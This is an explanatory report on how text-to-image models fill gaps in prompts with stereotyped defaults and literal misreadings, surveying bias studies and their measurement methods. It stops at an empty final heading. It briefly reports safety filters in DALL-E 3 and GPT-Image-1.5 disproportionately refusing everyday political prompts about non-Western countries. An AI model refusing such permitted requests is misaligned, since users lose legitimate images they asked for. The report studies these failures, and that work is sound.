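# How text-to-image models misread prompts on sensitive subjects: stereotypes, implied relationships and literal interpretation

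## How a prompt becomes an image, and where a misreading can enter

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. It learns how words and pictures go together from millions or billions of captioned images, mostly taken from the web. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 brought the technology to the general public in the summer of 2022. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

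OpenAI's current models, released on 4 November 2026, are GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, which is faster, and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, which handles finer detail. Google's image models are called Nano Banana and build on Gemini, its general-purpose model family. Tack (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, gives their technical names: Nano Banana 2 is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and Nano Banana Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reported that version 2.1 took over in Google's image editor in mid-November. Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, announced the next version on 8 December. Researchers who want to see inside a model mostly use open ones, such as Qwen-Image or FLUX.2, because anyone can download and examine their files. The models whose inner workings are best documented are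 therefore ones that most people never use.

### What a sentence leaves open

Take the prompt "a doctor talking to a woman in a kitchen". It fixes one person's job, the other person's gender, an activity and a room. Someone who sat down to paint the scene would have to decide a good deal more:

- the doctor's gender (one detail)
- the race and age of both people (four)
- how they know each other: physician and patient, colleagues, a married couple, mother and daughter (one)
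- what each of them is wearing (two)
- how each of them stands or sits (two)

That makes ten open details, not counting smaller ones such as the kitchen tiles. If each had only two possible values, 2^10, or 1,024, pictures would fit the sentence equally well. A prompt like this is underspecified, and what a model usually draws for an open detail is the model's default.

A novelist can leave out a doctor's face, but a picture of a doctor facing the viewer has to show one. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) describes the model as having to "fill in the blanks" with whatever cultural knowledge its training data contained. The researchers asked the three 2022 systems for portraits of, for example, a "friendly", "powerful" or "poor" person, and recorded the gender, skin colour and age of whoever appeared. None of the prompts mentioned gender, but when asked for a "portrait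 of a person" with no adjective, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion tended to draw women and DALL-E 2 tended to draw men. The prompts for the first two also included the name of a colour film, to get realistic photographs, so the wording may account for some of the difference between the models.

Could a model decline to guess? Fraser and colleagues take up two strategies that Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran proposed in 2022. One is to answer an ambiguous prompt with an ambiguous picture, say of a figure seen from behind. The three systems seldom did this. At least one rater found no clue to the person's gender in 6% of the images from Midjourney and from Stable Diffusion, and in none of DALL-E 2's. The highest rate for any attribute was 11%, for age in Stable Diffusion. (The prompts did ask for portraits, which pushes a model towards showing a face, so looser prompts would probably leave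 more open.)

The other strategy, answering with a varied set of pictures, helps only people who look at the whole set. Someone who asks for a single picture of a doctor gets one gender and one skin colour, even if the model's output is balanced over a thousand requests. Developers can make the defaults less lopsided, but each picture still involves a guess about details the prompt leaves out.

Most users want image models to fill in details that a prompt implies but doesn't state. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt for an outdoor crowd in Bethel, New York, on 16 August 1969, with clothing and staging to match. The place and date are those of the Woodstock festival, which the prompt never names because the model is meant to supply the rest. OpenAI advises users to check the result for historical accuracy.

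### Two opposite errors

Filling a gap becomes an error when the model adds something the user did not say and would not accept, such as a race, a romance or a national costume. Image models also err by drawing things the user mentioned but did not mean to be shown. For example, a prompt for "birds like black arrows" may produce an image with arrows in the sky.

Fraser and colleagues encountered both in one experiment. All three systems tended to produce images of darker-skinned men for "poor", although the word describes only a person's money. The researchers also had to drop "cold" from their list of character traits, because a prompt for a cold person could produce an image of someone who was physically freezing.

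Fixing the first error can cause the second. A longer prompt leaves fewer gaps for the model to fill with defaults, but it also gives the model more to draw. If the added words describe moods or comparisons, the model may draw them literally.

Most wrong guesses are harmless, such as showing an electric stove when the user imagined a gas one. This report calls a subject "sensitive" when a wrong guess can demean or sexualise the person in the picture, as it can with identity, intimacy, religion, illness, poverty and children. For example, if the model puts the doctor's hand on the woman's waist, a medical conversation becomes a love scene. The same default pose would be far worse if the prompt had mentioned a girl instead of a woman.

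### From prompt to picture, step by step

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) call this step prompt revision in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. The language model usually also receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on how to read and expand requests. The revised prompt is often longer than the original.

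OpenAI's developer documentation gives an example in which the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, makes both animals "cute and friendly" and adds a "warm, heartwarming style". The original didn't make clear which animal wore the scarf, and it didn't specify a mood. These changes are harmless here, but the same treatment could turn the kitchen scene into "a kind male doctor in a white coat comforts a worried woman in a cosy family kitchen". This invented example reads like a typical revision, and it contains half a dozen details that nobody asked for, which every later step treats as if the user had typed them.

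Revision also varies from run to run. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a help page for the company's Imagen models, shows two different rewrites of a sample request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh. One has a tailored tuxedo and a hat "perched jauntily"; the other has a black jacket and a "proud posture". Some of the variety among finished pictures therefore comes from differences in the rewritten prompts.

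Few users see this revision. Urman and colleagues note that people typically can't switch it off, and that the revised prompt is visible through the API (the interface that programmers use) but not on the websites. Google lets programmers disable the Imagen rewriter, which is on by default, and returns the rewritten text only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Microsoft offered no such switch for DALL-E 3 on its cloud service. Being able to see and control revision matters because Urman and colleagues trace some of the cultural stereotypes in finished pictures to it.

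Next comes the text encoder. The prompt goes in, revised or not, and an embedding comes out: a long list of numbers that steers the drawing. Older systems used comparatively simple encoders, and many newer ones use a full language model. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, write the process as two functions:

*e* = *f*(*u*; *s*)  and  *x* = *g*(*e*, *ε*)

Here *u* is the user's prompt, *s* the system prompt and *e* the embedding that the encoder *f* computes from them. The image generator *g* then makes the picture *x* from the embedding and some random noise, *ε*. In the open models that Park and colleagues studied, the system prompt takes effect inside *f*, so any additions are numbers and there is no rewritten sentence to read.

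Park and colleagues decoded those numbers back into text. The prompts were neutral, such as "A botanist", but the decoded text often contained gendered words. Its demographic details matched those of the finished images 64% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, since two heavily skewed sets of outputs will often agree by chance. Still, the gendered words suggest that the embedding can already represent a doctor as a man before image generation begins. A comparison could also go wrong at this stage if the embedding retains the arrows but not the word "like".

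The image generator takes the embedding and the noise and produces the picture. Different noise gives a different picture from the same prompt. The generator also has to fill in whatever the embedding leaves open. OpenAI's prompting guide illustrates this with a prompt for a paper-cut football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium, which leaves the trophy, the uniforms and any lettering to the model. OpenAI ran the prompt at three settings of "complexity", which controls how much the model plans before it draws. At the low setting, the trophy had a crown on it. At medium, it had a laurel wreath, and the shirts had crests. At high, the players wore blue, and the sign was in the stands instead of in front of the team. OpenAI made only one image per setting, so noise may explain these differences as much as planning does. In the kitchen example, the generator likewise has to choose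 the doctor's face and how close together the two people are.

Filters are the last stage, although OpenAI also puts some at the start. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the models just before the current ones, describes three checks. A language model screens the request before it reaches the image system. A second model then screens all text and images that go into the image tool, and inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and 1.09% of the attempts on the Sunburst model got through.

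The filters' categories matter more here than their miss rates. OpenAI reports results for sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing and a remaining category that includes religious figures. It has no category for stereotypes or for relationships the user never mentioned. A harmless-looking picture of a male doctor and his wife would presumably pass every check, even if the prompt specified neither the doctor's gender nor a marriage.

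Filters can also misread a prompt. Urman and colleagues sent 8,960 prompts about everyday situations to three commercial systems and retried each refused prompt up to five times. Google's Imagen 4 produced an image for every prompt. DALL-E 3 produced none for 152 prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 none for 105, and both disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries.

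### How researchers score the pictures

The noise changes every picture, so one image proves very little, and researchers generate many for each prompt. Park and colleagues made ten for each of 1,024 prompts, or 10,240 per model. Fraser and colleagues made twelve for each adjective. That is a small sample, since a fair coin comes up heads eight or more times in twelve tosses about one time in five. Eight men among twelve "confident" people could easily be luck. For their main comparisons, Fraser and colleagues pooled four or six adjectives at a time.

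Someone then has to decide what each picture shows. Fraser and colleagues did this themselves, with three raters per image, and measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for gender in DALL-E 2's pictures but only 0.54 for skin colour in Stable Diffusion's, partly because lighting changes how skin looks. The raters' expectations could also have influenced their judgments, which is a risk whenever researchers rate images for their own study.

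People can't easily label ten thousand images per model, so larger studies use a model judge, which is a vision-language model that takes in pictures and text and outputs a description of what a picture shows. Park and colleagues used a version of Meta's Llama to answer their questions about the images, and found high agreement with two other models. This agreement suggests that random mistakes are rare, but it is much weaker evidence against mistakes that the models share. For example, all three would agree if each had learned to label a woman beside a doctor as a nurse.

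Urman and colleagues had their judge model describe each image freely, then compared the vocabulary across countries. They acknowledge that such models are biased themselves, but argue that comparing countries reduces the problem. It does if the model is about equally wrong about every country, which is hard to know.

Even with perfect labels, a bias score depends on the standard of comparison. Park and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1 that measures how far the pictures depart from an even split across categories. They count three genders, so five men and five women among ten doctors would not score 0, because the third category is empty. They acknowledge that an even split is a simple reference point and that what counts as fair depends on the context.

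Prompt fidelity, or how well the picture matches the prompt, is a poor guide to either error. In Park and colleagues' comparison, the group of models with higher fidelity scores also had the more skewed defaults. This can happen because all 1,024 versions of the kitchen scene match the sentence, including the most stereotyped one. Similarly, a sky full of arrows matches "birds like black arrows" fairly well.

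## What models draw when the prompt leaves a person's gender, race or age open

The simplest way to find a model's default is to ask for a person and add no description. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each model made 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200 across both models, and the face-analysis program DeepFace estimated the gender, race and age of the people in them.

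DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the people as white. Gemini drew mostly women (93.7%) while GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men (70.6%), so the combined figure of 61.5% women describes neither model. Both mostly drew young adults, with a mean estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5. Children and old people rarely appeared.

The wording used for a person strongly affected which gender GPT Image 1.5 drew, but had little effect on Gemini. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and 63.7% for "a person", but drew women 72.5% of the time for "someone". Gemini drew women at least 86.5% of the time for all four phrases tested. A test of GPT Image 1.5 that used only one of these phrases could have found a default to men or to women, depending on the phrase.

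The race figure is less certain than it looks. Balestri also measured skin colour directly, after correcting for lighting. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's faces fell into types III and IV of the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which are medium tones. Yet DeepFace labelled only 65 of Gemini's 1,600 people as anything other than white. Balestri attributes some of the darker readings to blush and warm make-up on the women. DeepFace may also have counted some Latino or Middle Eastern faces as white. The near absence of Black and Asian people is harder to explain this way. DeepFace found none in Gemini's pictures, and 38 Black and 6 Asian people in GPT Image 1.5's.

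Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected for an earlier bias toward men. This is a guess, because the study treated both models as black boxes, and a system prompt or a hidden step that rewrites prompts could produce the same result.

Newer models also have skewed defaults. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on emergency scenes that specified nothing about the people. All seven departed from an even split on gender, age and skin tone. The gender skew was the largest on average, varied most between models, and grew most when the scene changed from an ordinary one to an emergency.

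### Everyday activities, places and jobs

For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open models. They discarded pictures that had no identifiable person or showed men and women together, which left about 2.29 million. A vision-language model then labelled each person's gender from a cropped image, so that a background such as a kitchen or garage wouldn't affect the label.

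Women made up 88% of the people in pictures of baby care, 83% for shopping and 68% for laundry, but 13% for watching television, 8% for car maintenance and 3% for mowing. The figure was 24% for prompts about making money, a group that included worrying about it. Some of these splits follow real habits, but others don't. Women appeared in only 9% of the gaming pictures, although Girrbach and colleagues cite research which found that the typical male computer gamer is more stereotype than fact.

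Images for prompts about places showed mostly men, unless the place had to do with children, teaching or certain kinds of shopping. Prompts about objects gave the most balanced results, many of them near 40% women. Prompts about occupations gave the most lopsided results, with 96% women for nursing jobs and about 1% for construction jobs. Much of the earlier research tested only occupations, so it measured an extreme case.

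Girrbach and colleagues also varied the noun, using "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague" as well as "a person" and "an individual". On average, the noun made little difference in these five models, unlike in GPT Image 1.5. Their prompts included an activity or an object, which may have mattered more than the noun. Because they discarded pictures showing both men and women, we can learn little from their figures about who does what when a man and a woman share a scene.

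### The same prompt in another language

Translating a prompt can change the gender of the person in the picture. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) show two pictures that the same model made from the same starting noise, one for the English "doctor" and one for the German "Doktor". The pictures are nearly identical except for the person's gender.

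The researchers, mostly from the technical universities of Darmstadt and Munich, wrote 3,630 prompts in nine languages about 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. Five multilingual models made 100 pictures for each, more than 1.8 million altogether. The measure of bias was the mean absolute deviation:

MAD = (1/|*X*|) Σ |*P*(*x*) − 0.5|

Here *X* is the set of prompts and *P*(*x*) is the share of one gender in the pictures for prompt *x*. The absolute value stops opposite skews from cancelling out. If 90% of the accountants a model draws are men and 90% of the nurses are women, the average share of men is 50%, but the MAD is 0.4. With 100 pictures per prompt, a model with no skew would still have a MAD of about 0.04 by chance.

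In German, it can be unclear whether a prompt leaves gender open. "Doktor" is grammatically masculine, but by convention it can also mean a doctor of either gender, so an image of a man fits one of two legitimate readings. Grammar can't fully explain the bias, though. According to TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), switching from French to Spanish raised the bias substantially, even though both languages distinguish male and female job titles in the same way.

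Friedrich and colleagues tested two alternatives to the masculine noun. They described the job without naming it, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", and they used the German gender star, which combines the masculine and feminine forms in one word, such as "Doktor\*in". Both reduced the bias only slightly, and neutral wording also made the pictures match their prompts less well. Explicitly feminine job titles had a much stronger effect, but they produced almost only women, so they don't help a user who wants to leave the gender open.

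*BAFIS* (2026), a later comparison of English and German prompts, found that gender bias was stronger in English for most job categories, while the preference for white faces was stronger in German. The gender result had exceptions. With plain job titles, for example, the model Playground v2.5 drew about 70% men in English and over 80% in German.

### When the user asks for the opposite

Users can try to override a default by specifying the gender, race or age they want, but this was unreliable in early systems. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) reported that stereotypes persisted even when users requested specific counter-stereotypes. The paper showed this with examples and did not establish how often it happened.

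*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what models draw when a prompt leaves a person's gender, race or age open. It began with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs in which people wrote down common stereotypes to test language models. A language model turned each pair into a "unit" with four parts: a subject, a relation, a stereotypical attribute and the opposite attribute. Together the units form a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by labelled links.

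One source pair reads "Jerome / Tom was very fast and athletic". The language model took the names as signs of race and produced this unit:

- **subject:** fast and athletic
- **relation:** associated with
- **stereotypical attribute:** Black person
- **opposite attribute:** White person

It then used three prompts for the same scene. The neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field". The stereotype prompt replaces "A person" with "A Black person", and the counter-stereotype prompt replaces it with "A White person". The neutral prompt shows what the model draws by default, and the other two show whether it follows instructions that match or contradict the stereotype.

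Qwen-Image drew every prompt three times with different noise. Two model judges scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. Dai and colleagues then calculated which explicit picture the neutral one resembled more:

Δ*x* = |*s*ₙ − *s*ₐ| − |*s*ₙ − *s*ₛ|

Suppose the neutral picture of a sprinter scores 4, the counter-stereotypical picture 1 and the stereotype picture 5. The neutral score is 3 points from the counter-stereotypical score and 1 point from the stereotype score, so Δ*x* is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive value means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. Dai and colleagues kept a unit only if at least one judge gave it a positive average, which left 1,831 of 4,705 candidates.

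In the retained scenes, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52.5% of pictures from neutral prompts and the opposite in 5.4%. The judge detected neither attribute in the rest. A stricter judge, GPT-5.4, detected the stereotype in 37.0% and the opposite in 3.5%.

Dai and colleagues selected the scenes for showing a stereotype in Qwen-Image, so the 52% is not a general rate of stereotyping. Before selection, only about a third of the candidates leaned that way by one judge's ratings. When the researchers redrew a sample with fresh noise, 61.2% of the kept scenes still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones, so the lean was not just luck.

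Two other features of the benchmark limit how much the figure shows about gender, race and age. The largest category, with 698 scenes, covers professions, and many of its contrasts are about character, such as a smart chess player versus a dumb one. The age category has only 37 scenes. Some of the neutral prompts also hint at one side. A language model found such hints in 63% of a sample of 300 candidate scenes.

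The results for explicit requests are more revealing. The table groups the scenes by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype request succeeds | Opposite request succeeds | Opposite request yields the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
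| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Qwen-Image could score the 97% in the bottom row without following the extra word in the prompt, because it drew the stereotype in those scenes even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Counter-stereotypical requests better test whether the model follows the instruction, and there it succeeded 54% of the time. When it failed, it usually drew the stereotype. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture that the researchers sampled.

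Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes, did worse. Where its own default was strongest, it followed 96.4% of requests that matched the stereotype and 37.8% of requests for the opposite.

Dai and colleagues also gave the neutral prompts to two commercial models and scored the results on the same 0-to-5 scale. GPT Image 2 had the highest average of the four models at 3.49, above Qwen-Image at 3.39, even though the scenes were picked for Qwen-Image's defaults. Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16, but it returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, mostly about race, religion and professions, so its score covers an easier set of prompts. All four models drew a white couple for a prompt about a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony.

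These scores can't be read as percentages, and another judge model gave averages about half as high, though it also rated GPT Image 2 the most stereotyped. The researchers measured the gap between the two kinds of request only in Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, so the 54% may not apply to commercial models. GPT Image 2's images matched 99.6% of its neutral prompts, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image, and it may well follow explicit requests better too. Rewriting the neutral prompts helped mainly when the stereotype to avoid was already known.

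### Are newer models fairer?

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 pictures in total. Men made up 77.0% of the people in pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% in those from 2.1, 81.0% in those from SDXL and 70.1% in those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

The apparent progress in the last figure came almost entirely from jobs that women traditionally hold, where the share of men fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in the newest version. In traditionally male jobs, it stayed around 95%. The average distance from an even split was therefore about the same in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (29.1 points) as in version 1.5 (28.9). The share of people whom DeepFace labelled white rose from 56.7% to 62.0%.

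The title is broader than the study supports. All four versions tested belong to one open family, released between 2022 and 2024, and Gupta and Brown didn't test Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also compared the Stable Diffusion versions with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, using only 20 pictures per job. Across five jobs, GPT-image-1 drew 68.5% men, against 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions.

Defaults also appear to differ between developers. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) is a broader test, which gave 75 job prompts to 13 commercial models. In 12 of them, men appeared significantly more often in traditionally male jobs than in traditionally female ones. The exception was Amazon's Nova Canvas, which drew men in 64% of the male jobs and 37.5% of the female ones, a difference that was not significant. Nova Canvas was older than several of the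 models that did worse, including GPT Image 1, so a model's release date does not reliably predict its defaults.

Contreras concludes that strong bias is avoidable and depends on design choices. The study is reasonable evidence that models differ but weak evidence that Nova Canvas is fair. Each model made one picture per prompt, so the 64% comes from 25 pictures, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Contreras also works for Aymara, which makes the evaluation software used in the study.

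A model can have a good overall gender balance and still stereotype strongly by job. Runway's Gen-4 drew men 46.7% of the time overall, but 96% of the time for traditionally male jobs and 4% for traditionally female ones, the widest gap of the 13 models tested.

Girrbach and colleagues found that the larger models they tested were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones. GPT Image 2's score in *IMPLICIT-Bench* is evidence against steady improvement from one model to the next, although no single test covers OpenAI's successive models. None of these studies tested GPT-Image-2.6 or Nano Banana 3.

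### Do the defaults only mirror the world?

Real-world proportions can't explain Balestri's results. About half of all people are women, so a model that matched the population would not draw 94% women or 71% men for a generic person. Someone might use real-world proportions to defend mostly male pictures of engineers, since most engineers are men, but that argument doesn't apply here.

For occupations, researchers can check the claim against workforce statistics. If a model reflects the world, its pictures have the same gender split as the job. If it amplifies the world's imbalance, its pictures are further from an even split in the same direction. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use this formula:

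*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* is the percentage in the reference data. A positive *A* means amplification.

In Gupta and Brown's figures for scientists, women hold 48% of the jobs in the broad US category but made up only 1% to 18% of the scientists pictured, depending on the version. Even at 18%, *A* is 32 − 2 = 30 points. The US category includes psychologists, who are mostly women, but even physics, at about 20% women, has a higher share than the pictures from any of the four versions.

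The formula is misleading when a model reverses the imbalance. Women make up 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those SDXL draws. Here *A* is 19 − 42 = −23, which would count as a reduction in bias, although the share of women in SDXL's pictures is 61 points below their share of the workforce. Seshadri and colleagues leave such cases out of their calculation. Hairdressing is stereotypically female, so SDXL's error looks more like a general tendency to draw men than a stereotype about the job.

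Contreras's averages show both effects:

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionally male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Traditionally female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The pictures show a higher share of men than the workforce in every row. This exaggerates the imbalance in jobs held mostly by men and slightly reduces it in jobs held mostly by women. (Contreras's text describes the last row as having a lower share of men than the workforce, but the study's averages show a higher one.) Girrbach and colleagues found a similar asymmetry across 365 occupations. Depending on the model, the pictures exaggerated the imbalance in 79% to 88% of jobs held mostly by men and in 41% to 63% of those held mostly by women.

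The models might still mirror their training data, even though they don't simply mirror the workforce. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines amplification relative to that data. Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison for two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images are public. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those the model drew. Across 62 occupations, the apparent amplification in version 1.4 averaged 12.57 percentage points.

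Most of it came from the way people write captions. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned the person's gender, compared with only 30% for male mechanics. Linguists use the term markedness for this habit of treating one group as the norm and labeling only the others. A model trained on such captions learns to associate "female mechanic" with women and plain "mechanic" mostly with men. Researchers' test prompts leave gender out, so they resemble the captions that also omit it, and the images with those captions show a higher share of men.

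When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and had no gender words, the amplification fell to 4.35 points. It disappeared for engineers, because women made up only about 10% of these training images of engineers.

This accounts for much of the skew in those early models but doesn't make it harmless. A user who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, even though the collection contains 25%. The same explanation suggests that adding photographs of female engineers would do little to change the default if their captions all say "female engineer".

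Comparisons with real populations are rarer for race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that contained a US surname, place or occupation with known demographics, and compared the people in the pictures with the real figures. Of the three models tested, Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most, and for surnames and places it had the largest mismatch for Black people. In Contreras's test the same model came closest of the 13 to the gender imbalance of the US workforce, so a model can match the real figures relatively well on gender and still match them poorly on race.

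## What models add when the prompt names a country, a culture, an income or a disability

A detail that the user states can also change the details that the model fills in. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, compared the pictures that Flux-1, an open model, made for "a person making pizza" and "a person making sushi". The pizza makers were mostly white men, often with beards and hats. Although the word "sushi" doesn't imply a woman, the sushi makers were mostly Asian women, and they were younger on average.

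These additions probably come from the training data, because captions rarely separate what a word means from whatever else was in the picture. Adding "sushi" to a prompt can therefore change how likely the model is to draw a woman, along with the person's race, age and clothes and the room, even if the user only meant to change the food.

Naming a country in a prompt can lead models to add stereotyped national details. *Culture in Action* (2025) examined generated pictures of social activities in different countries and listed what the models exaggerated. Celebrations in China had pagoda-style roofs, silk robes and red lanterns, while those in Iran had giant domes, traditional robes and "minarets in every scene". In commercial systems, the step that rewrites the user's prompt adds much of this detail, but Urman and colleagues found that for India the image models also drew bindis (forehead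 marks), dhotis (wrapped garments for men) and curry when the prompt had not been rewritten.

Models can add details associated with a country even when the prompt doesn't name one. When *SoS* (2026) tested prompts in several languages, Finnish ones often led to snowy forests, and trees appeared in more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures. If a prompt gives no hint of a place, the picture tends to look American. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared such pictures with ones whose prompts named the United States and found a close match in two open models. Captions may explain this too, because someone who photographs a street in Ohio has little reason to write "American street", just as captions for male mechanics seldom mention that they are men.

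### Income and skin colour

Among the 2022 systems, "poor" already tended to produce darker-skinned men. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested whether changing the family income in a prompt changes the skin colour in the portrait when the job stays the same. For each of 210 occupations, such as accountant, they asked three commercial generators for an ID-card portrait of someone "from a high income family" and another of someone "from a low income family". A second version of each prompt added a neutral expression, no makeup and a plain background. The generators produced 2,520 portraits, 840 each, and nearly all were usable.

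GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, then placed each face on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The last two columns of the table show the difference between low-income and high-income portraits under each version of the prompt.

| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Gap, basic prompt | Gap, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
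| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.69 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.65 | 1.43 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5 Image Mini, the gap of a step and a half is 1.82 times the typical spread within an income group (a measure called Cohen's *d*). If the scores followed a bell curve, a low-income portrait picked at random would be darker than a high-income one about nine times in ten.

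Most people in both the high-income and low-income portraits were light-skinned. Across the three generators, darker skin tones (6 to 10) made up 3.6% of the high-income portraits and 30.6% of the low-income ones. About nine in ten of all the darker-skinned people therefore came from low-income prompts. Gemini generated no darker-skinned people for the high-income prompts.

The stricter prompt slightly narrowed the gap between low-income and high-income portraits in all three generators, although each change was within the margin of error. The gap narrowed because the share of light-skinned people rose from 63.0% to 75.9% in the low-income portraits and hardly moved in the high-income ones, where it was already about 96%. Darker-skinned people therefore became rarer overall. The extra words only restricted the composition, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen if a user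 asked for varied skin tones.

On real photographs with known skin tones, GPT-5 mini's ratings were off by 0.93 of a step on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 human volunteers. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits, but an error tied to income would not. If GPT-5 mini rated the same face as darker above a worn collar, for instance, that would produce part of the gap by itself. Maurya and colleagues did not check its ratings of generated faces. Such an error seems unlikely to explain an entire gap of 1.5 steps, but it could exaggerate the gap.

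### Objects made for somebody

Naming a demographic group in the prompt can change a picture even when it contains no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) had five models generate pictures of eight everyday objects: cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. The plain prompt for a car was "car, one product only, no people". Nine variants named a future owner, as in "car for women" or "car for elderly". Each model made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. A vision-language model recorded eight attributes of each picture, such as colour, body type and whether there was any text.

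To measure how far the owner's identity changed the object, Choi and colleagues used a divergence score:

BDS = (1/|*A*|) Σ JS(*P*ₐ, *Q*ₐ)

*A* is the set of attributes. For each attribute *a*, *P*ₐ is the mix of values in the plain pictures and *Q*ₐ is the mix in the pictures for one group. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each mix with the average of the two. It runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they share no values.

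Suppose the plain prompt gives ten silver cars and ten red ones, and "car for women" gives twenty red ones. The divergence for colour is then 0.31. If all twenty were pink, it would be 1.

Averaged over all models and objects, the score was highest for elderly people (0.302), women (0.295) and Latinx people (0.291), and lowest for middle-aged (0.222) and white people (0.234). Choi and colleagues conclude that an object with no stated owner looks most like one made for someone middle-aged and white. That is plausible, though a low score could also mean that the models made little use of the words "for white people". GPT Image-1 sometimes printed the group's name on the product, as in a toaster labelled "Toaster for Elderly" and a clock that read "Latinx Time". This text raises the score even if the design is otherwise unchanged.

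In tests by Choi and colleagues, Flux 2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold, and GPT Image-1 made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while those for women were compacts and hatchbacks. Qwen-Image drew white cars for white people and black backpacks for Black people, possibly because it took the colour word literally. Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro both drew menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women". The researchers call this the most extreme bias they found, but someone searching a shop for "cup for women" might well want a menstrual cup.

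Real preferences differ between groups, as the study acknowledges, so some difference between the pictures is not a fault. It is more worrying that in 852 cases, or 26.6%, all 20 pictures shared the same value. That percentage is correct only if the total is 3,200 (5 models × 8 objects × 10 prompts × 8 attributes), so each case is a single attribute. Twenty pictures with the same plain background would apparently count as much as twenty pictures of rose gold laptops.

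Choi and colleagues retested three models with "avoiding stereotypical styles" added to the prompt, and the differences between groups fell by 30.9% on average. In GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, however, the pictures within each group became more alike. GPT Image-1 replaced its separate default cars for men and women with nearly the same design for both. Nano Banana 2, which is newer than the models in the main test, also made rose gold laptops for women.

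### Health and charity pictures

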